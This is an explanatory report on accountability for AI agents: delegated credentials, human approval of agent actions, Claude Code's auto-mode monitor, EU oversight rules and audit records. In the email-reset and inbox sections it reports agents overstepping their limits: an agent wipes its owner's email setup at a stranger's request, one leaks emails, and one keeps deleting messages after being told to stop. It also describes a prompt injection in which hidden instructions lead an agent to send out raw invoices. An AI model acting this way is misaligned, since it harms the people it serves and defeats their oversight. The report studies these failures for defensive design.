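The person who approved an override can answer for it only if the retailer's records show who approved it and which program used it. Often the records name someone else. Suppose a support clerk set up the refund agent for a trial using her own login to the payment system, and nobody changed the login before the launch. If the agent then refunds $150 on her day off for a parcel that did arrive, the payment log will show that the clerk paid it.

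According to *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), people now commonly give agents their personal or work credentials. A shared login can mislead an investigator about who took an action. The retailer may blame the clerk for the agent's payments, and the clerk can blame the agent if she refunds a friend who returned nothing. Shared logins therefore fail to provide non-repudiation, the property that people who authorised an action cannot plausibly deny it later.

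### Three ways to give an agent access

Instead of a borrowed login, many companies use a service account, which is a login for software. Several programs often share one. If the refund agent, a stock program and a nightly script all use the same login, the log won't show which one acted. *The Attribution Gap* (Kolhe, 2026) describes business teams connecting agents to finance software through generic accounts, which leaves nobody able to trace an error to a person. Kundan Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, so his view that most companies have this problem calls for some caution.

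A better arrangement gives the agent its own identity and records a human sponsor who authorised it.

| Arrangement | What the log shows | What an investigator can prove | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's login | The clerk paid $150 | Someone or something used her login | Whether it was her or the agent |
| A service account shared by three programs | "Refund service" paid $150 | Something with access to the account made the payment | Which program, and who put it to use |
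| The agent's own identity, with the operations manager as sponsor | The refund agent paid $150 under a permission from the manager | The payment used the agent's credential, and the manager had granted the permission | Whether someone stole the credential, and whether the payment was right |

The shared account leads to the kind of "fuzzy" verdict that Küsters and Müller reject: it was one of the three.

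The agent's own identity helps only if others can't easily copy it. NIST warns that many agents carry static keys, and anyone who obtains such a key can use it. Credentials reduce this risk if they expire quickly or work only when the agent proves it holds a separate secret key.

A single identity may still cover too many copies of an agent. In the week after the holidays, the retailer might run 40 copies of the refund agent at once, and only one of them might have read an attacker's message. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an identifier for each instance, roughly a single session with a single user. Ordinary user accounts and access keys don't separate sessions. The identifier can link to other information about the instance, such as past incidents or the instance that started it. If one agent creates hundreds of others to run an influence campaign, an investigator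 can follow those links back to the original.

Such identifiers need protection against attackers who alter them on the way to the recipient, forge new ones, or attach genuine ones to different agents. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now, mainly with agents that move money or contact people.

An identifier also has to lead to someone who can answer for the agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to the agent or its actions. They compare it to a licence plate. A plate leads the police to the car's registered owner, who may not have been driving. Similarly, a sponsor's name shouldn't settle who is to blame. The operations manager is the first person to ask about a refund, but the error may have come from the software firm's code.

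### How delegated credentials work

Most people have already delegated access to software, for example by letting a calendar service read their flight bookings. The calendar service doesn't get the airline password. It gets a token, a piece of data that allows it to do certain things for a certain time. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0, and a companion standard, OpenID Connect, establishes who the user is. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending both to agents. For the refund agent, this would work as follows:

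1. The operations manager logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for who she is.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which identifies it and can also describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to her identity and the agent's, and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how to check whether she has revoked it.
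4. The agent presents these tokens to the payment system, which verifies them before it pays.

The manager's signature is digital, so only someone with her secret key can produce it, but anyone can check it. South and colleagues want the limits written as rules that ordinary software can enforce. A language model may translate her plain English into these rules, but she has to check the translation, and South and colleagues accept that she may miss a subtle error.

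An agent may in turn delegate part of its task to another agent. Each delegation may then only narrow the permission. If Pᵢ is the set of actions that link i allows, a valid chain of n links satisfies

Pₙ ⊆ … ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁

where ⊆ means "contains nothing outside". The amount limit at the end of the chain can't exceed any limit above it, and the permission can't outlast any earlier one.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey systems whose tokens let a holder add restrictions but never remove them, so no holder can widen the permissions they were given. This protection covers only what the token contains. If a language model chose too wide a permission at the start, every later permission can be narrower and still too wide.

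South and colleagues describe a looser method for agents that communicate in ordinary language. The receiving agent replies with its interpretation of what it is allowed to do, in a structured format, and the user or the first agent approves it. This works between companies with different software, but the receiving agent can still misunderstand. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) write in *Who Governs the Machine?* that agents today pass instructions and credentials through chains that companies rarely verify cryptographically.

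### One refund through the chain

Suppose the main refund agent decides on claims and a sub-agent makes the payments. A customer is owed $85 for order 4417. The retailer would record these fields:

| Field | Manager to main agent | Main agent to sub-agent | Sub-agent to payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| From | Operations manager | Main agent, session 8812 | Sub-agent, session 8812-3 |
| Purpose | Refunds under the returns policy | Refund for order 4417 | Pay the refund for order 4417 |
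| Limit | $200 each, $5,000 in any 24 hours | $85, once | $85 |
| Expires | 31 January | 14 January, 2:10 p.m. | 14 January, 2:10 p.m. |
| May delegate? | Yes, to the sub-agent | No | No |
| Rests on | The manager's verified identity | Fingerprint of the manager's permission | Fingerprint of the main agent's permission |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from the exact content of the permission. Changing $85 to $86 gives a different code. The payment system follows the fingerprints back to the manager, checks every signature, and confirms that each link is within the one above it. A break can show up in several ways:

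- The main agent gives the sub-agent a limit of $850. This exceeds the manager's $200, so the payment system refuses, and the software firm has to explain why its agent tried to grant more than it had.
- The request is for order 4471, but the permission is for order 4417. Either the sub-agent made a mistake or someone altered the request.
- The same request arrives twice. An attacker may have copied it, or the sub-agent may have tried again after losing its connection.
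- No permission from the manager stands behind the request. Someone may have started an unapproved agent.

Signatures can't enforce a running total. Suppose the agent has paid $4,900 in the past 24 hours, and two sub-agents each ask to pay $85 at the same moment. Either payment would fit under the $5,000 cap, but together they would bring the total to $5,070. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the amount against a central total before issuing a single-use credential. The first request would reserve $85 and leave $15, so the second would fail.

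The payment system also has to check whether anyone has revoked a permission further up the chain, because a signature check won't show this. If the manager pauses the agent at 2:05, the sub-agent's permission still looks valid until 2:10. If the system can't check for revocation, short expiry times limit the damage. At 50 refunds an hour with permissions that last ten minutes, about eight refunds, worth at most $1,600, could still go through after a pause.

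Zhou and Zhang point out that an action's approval can also end while the action waits in a queue. If the retailer sends its refunds to the bank overnight, it should check the permissions again before the money moves. Zhou and Zhang also describe a system for agents that receive permission from more than one person. When one person withdraws permission, the agent keeps its access as long as an independent permission remains. The log then has to show which permission the agent used for each payment, or the wrong manager may have to explain the payment.

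The manager who sponsors the agent may also change jobs. Her permission should end when she leaves, and her successor should review it before signing a new one. Otherwise the log will still list someone who can no longer stop the agent.

### Standards in use and in draft

The retailer could build much of the chain today with basic standards already in wide use, including OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, which gives programs their own cryptographic identities. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, also relies on OAuth. Zhou and Zhang note that the protocol's authorisation rules set only coarse limits, so the retailer would have to add a rule such as "order 4417 only". The extensions by South and colleagues and both proposals by Chan and colleagues are research designs, and no trial has yet shown that they improve attribution.

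NIST's work on standards for agents is at an early stage. The February draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) consists mostly of questions, including how to bind an agent's actions to human authorisation. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a conference session on 10 November. NIST is still only planning a demonstration project, and the project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists a draft project description among the steps to come.

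The first phase would cover agents that companies use internally, but not external agents from untrusted sources. It could therefore help the retailer manage its refund agent, but not handle requests from a customer's shopping agent that writes in to claim a refund. NIST acknowledges that a company may struggle to tell such an agent from a human, especially if the customer has given the agent her password.

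*Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026), an internet draft from July 2026, is more specific but has less standing. Mih, Sato and colleagues submitted it as individuals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The task force has not endorsed the draft, which expires on 6 January 2027 unless they update it. It would combine evidence on four questions: whether the agent had permission, which human authorised the exact action, what the agent did, and whether the software enforced the rules. Only the part on human authorisation has detailed text so far.

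This part of the check requires a signature from a named person, made before the action and covering its exact content, and the check fails if the signature is missing. It must also reject an approval signed afterwards and presented as prior permission, which would stop a manager from adding one after a complaint. Mih and colleagues distinguish a "verified" signature, which is mathematically valid, from an "accepted" one, where the recipient also trusts the signer. Neither shows that the signer had enough authority to approve the action.

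The requirement doesn't suit routine refunds. If the agent grants 100 a day, the manager would have to sign 100 times, and she would soon stop reading what she was signing. Under the draft, some of the four questions can go unanswered for a given action, so the retailer could rely on her general permission for ordinary refunds and require a specific signature only for unusual ones.

*Provable Authority* describes three published industry protocols for purchases made by agents. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol standardises how agents check out, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant verify an agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's permission as a signed mandate, tied by a hash to the contents of the transaction, and returns a receipt. If a customer's agent buys a $300 mixer and she later denies allowing it, the mandate would let the retailer check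 whether she approved that purchase. Researchers have proposed additions to Google's protocol to prevent the reuse of mandates, which can be a risk when many transactions run at once.

### The agent that reset its email

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an agent took a destructive step at the request of someone with no authority over it. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had email accounts and could run commands on their own virtual machines. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher, Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, emailed Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email.

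Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped the email setup on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. Chris had to reinstall the setup by hand. Shapira and colleagues sometimes call this deleting the mail server, but the provider's server was unaffected, and Chris could still see the email there.

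Ash asked the wrong person for confirmation. If the email software had required permission traceable to Chris before a reset, Natalie's approval would not have been enough. Zhou and Zhang likewise write that information can influence an agent's decisions without granting it authority. A customer may ask the refund agent for $500, and the agent should consider her claim, but her request can't raise the agent's $200 limit.

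A delegation chain would have prevented the reset only if something had checked it before the reset ran. Ash could run commands freely on its machine. If Chris had signed a permission covering all of those commands, the chain would have been valid, because Chris had authorised Ash and Ash ran the command. Anyone reading only those records might conclude that Chris had approved the reset. The records therefore need to show who requested the action as well as who authorised the agent.

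Even complete records would not have settled who should answer for the damage. Shapira and colleagues had the full conversation, so nobody doubted that Natalie had made the request. But Chris gave the agent broad access, other people built the software that connected it to his email, and a company trained the model. Shapira and colleagues leave open how to divide the responsibility. The chain of authorisation also couldn't have shown that the email still existed, because it records permissions, not results.

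The experiment was meant to find failures, not to measure how often they occur, but similar behaviour occurred in another test. Agents carried out most requests from people who did not own them, and Ash gave one researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him.

### Limits of credentials and identifiers

A valid credential shows that someone gave permission, but not that anyone intended the particular action or that it was wise. Every signature in the chain can be correct even when the agent misreads a courier's record and pays $150, or follows instructions that an attacker hid in a customer's message. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on security guidance for agents, says that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments while appearing legitimate in audit logs.

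Like the $200 limit, credential checks on payments miss wrongful refusals, so the retailer has to record refusals separately, under the same agent identity and sponsor.

A broken chain also doesn't cancel what the retailer owes its customers. Under the law of agency, a company can be liable for what its agent did if an outsider reasonably believed the agent had authority. Courts have not yet settled how this applies to AI agents. South and colleagues hope that outsiders will rely less on appearances once they can verify an agent's permission. That is reasonable for two companies whose systems exchange tokens, but a customer who receives an email promising her a refund can't be expected to check a signature. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline responsible without needing a record of who had authorised its chatbot. Kolhe argues that the case exposed the lack of such a record,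 but the record matters more when the company has to find the fault or recover money from a supplier.

Identifiers can also reduce privacy. An identity provider that handles every login can see which services an agent visits and build a profile of its user. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different pseudonym, or using credentials that reveal only the necessary facts. A courier, for example, needs to know that the refund agent belongs to the retailer, but doesn't need the manager's name. Chan and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that a trusted intermediary could hold the real identity and release it for a legal claim, but a breach of the intermediary's records would expose many people at once.

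Small companies may find these systems hard to adopt. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 comments to NIST on agent security. Only one, from an association of app developers, directly warned that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones. Wallsten and Lam don't think this is a major problem yet, but they expect whichever identity design NIST chooses to become the default for everyone. Courts may also treat a voluntary standard as the benchmark for reasonable care. A small company without a delegation chain could then look negligent, even if its agent's supplier didn't offer one.

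Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to include. A user who runs one at home can register it and issue credentials for it, but no company can make them do so, and people who plan fraud have good reason not to. Other services can turn away agents without identifiers, as Weinstock suggests with his digital dog collar. Chan and colleagues argued in 2024 that such agents should keep their access, though a service that handles payments could limit how many requests they make. The milder rule suits refunds better, because a customer who is owed $240 is still owed it if her shopping agent has no identifier. The retailer can send her claim to a clerk instead of rejecting it.

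## Deciding which actions need human approval

A clerk who takes over a claim from the refund agent can refuse to pay it. The retailer could give her that power over every claim by making the agent propose each decision and wait for her to approve or reject it. A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve its action or can stop it before it takes effect.

That person has to prevent unintended harm and authorise consequential actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the first job to aviation and the second to autonomous weapons. An approval step can provide authorisation without preventing harm. Suppose the clerk approves 300 refunds in a morning without opening a courier's record. She has the authority to approve them, but nobody has checked the claims. If one of the parcels did arrive, the log will identify her as the person who approved the mistaken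 refund.

A person can also be "on the loop", watching the system and stepping in when something looks wrong, or "over the loop", setting its goals and reviewing its overall results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares these two roles with approving each decision, which gives the most control but is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions. Watching the system depends on vigilance, which fades. Reviewing overall results scales well but reveals harm to an individual late.

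### How many dangerous commands people stop

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. On most plans the default is now "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's evidence for the change.

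In the main experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check did equally well throughout.

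In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for single actions. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous one, because some of those rejections will be about taste or a misunderstood goal.

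Many users have also turned off at least some approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed the agent to run programs in languages such as Python, which in practice is almost as permissive. About 62% had used a mode that skips the prompts or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. A company should check its staff's settings before relying on the claim that its agents have a human in the loop.

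The 13.6% figure warrants caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits when customers let agents work for longer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's database is at risk. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command. Developers probably do better on systems they care about, but the experiment can't show how much better.

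The company also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. By that grading, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

The automatic check also does less well on subtler cases. An earlier version, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of these cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that such a check is better than asking people constantly,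 but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He would prefer to run agents without access to anything they could damage.

### What the approver adds to an automatic check

A company might hope that using both safeguards would catch nearly everything. The August figures allow a calculation, because Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that the check allowed:

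| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together they stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone stops 89.0%, so the human adds about half a percentage point.

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. At their usual rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16. They tended to notice the commands that the check would have blocked anyway, perhaps because those were the most blatant. A second safeguard is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, but the testers missed most of those commands too.

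The testers had to read every prompt, though. Someone who saw only the cases an automatic check couldn't settle would have far fewer to read and might read them properly. The experiment didn't test that arrangement.

Suppose a company uses both safeguards and one of those 110 commands destroys a customer's data. The records show that an employee approved the command, and she could have pressed "no". But 910 of 1,053 people in a similar position pressed "yes". Blaming her would usually be a false attribution, because the company asked her to do something most people can't do.

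If most people with the same screen and workload would have stopped the action, the approver should explain why she didn't. Otherwise, whoever chose to rely on her approval answers for the error. At the retailer, that is the operations manager, provided she decides how many claims each clerk must approve. The approver also answers for any approval she knew to be wrong.

The supplier of an automatic check has responsibilities too. Anthropic has published how often its check fails, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A customer who ignores that advice has little reason to complain if the check misses dangerous actions about as often as Anthropic reported. If it misses them much more often, the supplier owes the customer an explanation.

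### Why some approvers catch more

People did much better in two smaller experiments:

| Experiment | Requests per person | Harmful requests | Share of harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Often dozens | 1 | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 18 | 7 | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 12 | 6 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt showing consequences | 12 | 6 | 76% |

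Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of ordinary tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

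The standing rules protected people least. They blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, roughly 20 percentage points less than approving each action and 15 less than the automated review. A rule settles a decision in advance only if it is set to "allow" or "never", and the participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133.

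*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless by themselves. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so nothing on the screen reveals the problem. A customer who split a $600 claim into three would deceive the retailer's clerk in the same way.

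Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers different versions of an approval screen. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. They approved 24.2% with the best version, which showed the user's original instruction, the exact action, and a sentence on what the action would do given the earlier steps.

Most of the improvement came from the extra information itself. A plain chronological log with the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the remaining difference between the log and the better screen could be due to chance. The better screen also slowed a typical decision from 16 seconds to 33, and the volunteers approved fewer of the legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%.

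A clearer display can also give people unwarranted confidence. In one of the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

The three experiments in the table used different people and tasks, so their results don't show exactly what makes an approver effective. But in the two smaller experiments, people saw few requests, and a large share were bad. Someone who has just seen three bad requests in ten minutes will look closely at the next one. In real use, almost every request is fine. A designer can bring real use closer to the conditions in those experiments by sending people fewer requests and choosing the ones most likely to be wrong.

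### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to let it act without their approval more often, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code and the agents that customers build on its models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

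Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and intervening. It argues that a rule requiring human approval for every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety, and that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to intervene.

The data support the first half of that claim better than the second. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A rising interruption rate may therefore mean that people are steering the agent more, rather than catching more dangerous actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests that people who watch and interrupt read approval requests less closely, though this is still a hypothesis.

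Interrupting an agent also works only if the person has time to act. A developer can often test a change or undo it. Nearly half of the agents' actions on Anthropic's platform were for software engineering, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of all the actions were irreversible. The refund agent, however, can send money in a second, so by the time the manager notices a bad payment, they can only stop later ones.

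On complex tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask a question more often than people interrupt it. Models can also be good at following an explicit rule about when to ask. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models acted without asking in only 2 of 600 cases where a standing policy required approval. But Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent started deleting messages from her real inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting, and didn't stop when she told it to. When an approval matters, the action should therefore be held back by a separate program, like the one that enforces the $200 limit.

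### The case against requiring human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks many oversight rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws, one of which is that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. One practical reason, he said in the *Financial Times* in 2025, is that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (quoted in Hindi, *Green*, 2025).

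The other flaw is political, because promising that a human will check every decision makes a faulty or controversial algorithm easier to accept. An agency can then adopt it without showing that it works or that the government should use it at all. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error, so the oversight policy in effect creates a moral crumple zone. In Green's example, frontline staff in Detroit were blamed for a wrongful arrest that followed a false facial recognition match.

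He would replace this with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that any human check it proposes will work. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

The August experiment supports Green's first point, at least for people who approve long series of requests. His second point is harder to test, because showing that such policies lead to worse algorithms would require comparing agencies with and without them. But the second point doesn't depend entirely on the first, since a promise of human review could help a bad system get adopted even if the reviewers were fairly good.

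### When oversight has worked

The strongest argument for keeping people involved is that they sometimes have information the system lacks. Green himself discusses child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The staff had information about each report that the algorithm's score didn't reflect, and they were allowed to disagree with the score. In contrast, the testers in Anthropic's experiment had to judge a command mainly from its text, which the automatic check could read just as well.

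Removing people from decisions can also be disastrous. *Accountable AI* (Constantino, 2025) describes Robodebt, a system the Australian government introduced in 2016 to find overpaid welfare recipients. It compared welfare records with annual tax assessments and issued debts to anyone who couldn't prove it wrong. In 2019 the Federal Court found it unlawful, and the government had to return the money. Constantino argues that proper human oversight might have prevented the worst of the harm.

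The value of human oversight in Robodebt would have depended on where it was placed. Robodebt's method of calculating debts was wrong, so the same fault affected case after case. A clerk told to approve 200 debt notices a day would probably have approved them. A qualified person who examined the method on a few dozen cases, and had the authority to stop the launch, could have prevented far more harm in a week.

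*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for effective oversight. Two of them, causal power and epistemic access, closely match the control and knowledge that an answerable party needs. The overseer also needs self-control, which is difficult if she is exhausted or distracted, and fitting intentions, meaning she wants to prevent the harm and isn't just trying to clear her queue. After 50 prompts, most people are probably too tired or distracted to judge well, and a bonus for each claim processed could give them the wrong intentions.

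Oversight that meets these requirements is still not a complete defence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar, describes it as one layer of a larger system for managing risk and states that it can't address every risk. Reviewers can also introduce errors, and the framework counts oversight as effective only if it reduces the risk of those errors too. For example, a clerk who corrects 20 wrongful refusals but wrongly rejects 30 good claims has made things worse.

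### What the EU will require

Two articles of the EU's AI Act deal with human oversight of high-risk systems, one for those who build them and one for those who use them. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

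- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities.

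Under *Article 26*, in the same Commission edition, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs. If the system may pose a serious risk, the deployer must suspend it and tell the developer and the authorities. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often assume that an organisation chart satisfies the oversight rule. A chart doesn't show whether the people named on it have been trained or have the authority to stop the system.

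The two sets of duties depend on each other. The deployer can't give its staff a stop button that the developer didn't build, and a stop button is useless if staff aren't allowed to press it. Constantino therefore argues that oversight has to bind both parties.

The two articles address some of Green's objections by mentioning over-reliance and requiring overseers to have real authority. But neither sets a standard for how many errors an overseer must catch. Even if a developer warns users about over-reliance and a deployer trains its staff, those staff could still approve 19 out of 20 dangerous actions. To meet the purpose of the articles and not just their wording, a company would have to measure how well its overseers perform.

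These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. According to the law firm Cooley, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

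*EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, explains that a system in the first group that is already on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Existing systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030. Since refunds are not a high-risk use, the retailer can use the two articles as a checklist.

### Where to put the approvals

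The evidence supports having a person approve the plan, any serious and irreversible action, and cases too unusual for the system's rules to fit well. Everything else can go ahead within fixed limits, with someone checking a sample afterwards.

Human approval should start with the plan, because one decision covers many actions and people seem to review plans carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* likewise suggests that an agent should confirm the goal and scope of a task before it starts. Irreversible actions need approval because a later check can't undo them. Unusual cases also need approval, because that is when a person is most likely to have information the system lacks.

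*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a program that first blocks any action on a list of forbidden ones, then allows any on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person for approval. The designer classifies each action by whether someone can undo it and how much damage it could do. If the low-risk list is too short, people get so many requests that they stop reading them.

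Making an action reversible is often better than asking someone to approve it. The retailer could hold all bank refunds until 6 p.m. and let staff cancel them before then. Most payments under $200 would no longer need approval, and the customer would wait a few hours at most.

For the refund agent, the approvals might look like this:

| What needs approval | Who approves it | What the screen shows | If nobody responds |
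|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the returns policy or the agent's policy file | Operations manager | The published policy beside the file, and 20 old claims with their outcomes under the new rules | The agent stops deciding claims that the change affects |
| A refund above $200 | Support clerk | The claim, the courier's own record and the customer's other recent refunds | The money stays put, and another clerk gets the claim the next day |
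| A refusal of a claim above $100 | Support clerk | The rule the agent applied, beside the wording on the website | The refusal doesn't go out |
| Records that conflict, or a customer's third claim in a month | Support clerk | The conflicting records side by side, or all three claims | The claim stays open, and the manager sees it after two days |

Refusals are on the list even though the retailer can reverse them, because a refused customer may give up, and then nobody will reverse the refusal. In the coffee machine case, the clerk could have caught the outdated limit before the refusal went out, and the manager could have caught it when the policy changed.

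Suppose these rules send 300 of the month's 5,000 claims to a clerk. Checking them at three minutes each takes 15 hours, compared with 250 hours for checking every claim. The clerk sees about ten a day, few enough to read each one.

In the month with 100 errors, the stale policy file caused 60, and one proper comparison of the file with the website would have prevented them. If a clerk had had to approve each of the 5,000 decisions and had done no better than the testers in August, she would have stopped about 14 of the 100.

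The approvals would help less with the 25 errors from the software firm's bug, because those claims may look normal. The bug affects one claim in 200. A random sample of 200 claims checked by the manager would have about a 63% chance of including at least one affected claim, so the bug could easily go unnoticed for a month.

The list of actions that need approval tends to grow, because each complaint gives someone a reason to add another. If a clerk's queue rises from 10 claims a day to 100, she will soon be approving them without reading them. The manager should therefore look for approval requirements to remove. If clerks approved 199 of the last 200 refunds between $200 and $250, the manager might require approval only for refunds above $250. She should first recheck some of those 200 herself, because clerks who had stopped reading would have approved them too.

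## Keeping records and tracing an error to its source

To recheck a clerk's old approvals, the operations manager has to see what the clerk saw: the claim, the courier's record and the agent's reason for passing the claim on. If the system stored only "approved" and a time, she can't tell a careful decision from a careless one. A customer, an ombudsman or a court would have the same problem judging the refund agent's own decisions.

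Records are of little use unless someone has to act on them. Knight Capital's systems sent 97 automatic emails mentioning its fault before the market opened, but nobody had the job of reading them. Making someone responsible also does little good if they lack records. The German loan officers had to answer for every rejection but had no usable account of the reasons, so they made up their own.

### Three proposals for accountability by design

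Accountability by design means building a system so that an outside body can later check what the system did and get an explanation. Researchers disagree about what that body most needs to see.

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that organisations should be able to prove procedural regularity, meaning that they made every decision under rules announced in advance and applied consistently. Publishing the software's code would not prove this, because even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do, and a machine-learning system's decision rule comes from its data. A person who reads the published rule also can't tell whether the organisation applied it in her own case. Some rules have to stay partly secret, such as how a tax authority picks returns to audit.

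Their alternative relies on cryptographic commitments. Before deciding any cases, the organisation publishes a short code calculated from its decision rule. The code reveals nothing about the rule, but if a court later orders the organisation to disclose the rule, anyone can check it against the code to confirm that it hasn't changed. Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets the organisation prove that a decision followed from the committed rule without revealing the rule. The talk *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* combines the two techniques into an audit log whose integrity the public can check.

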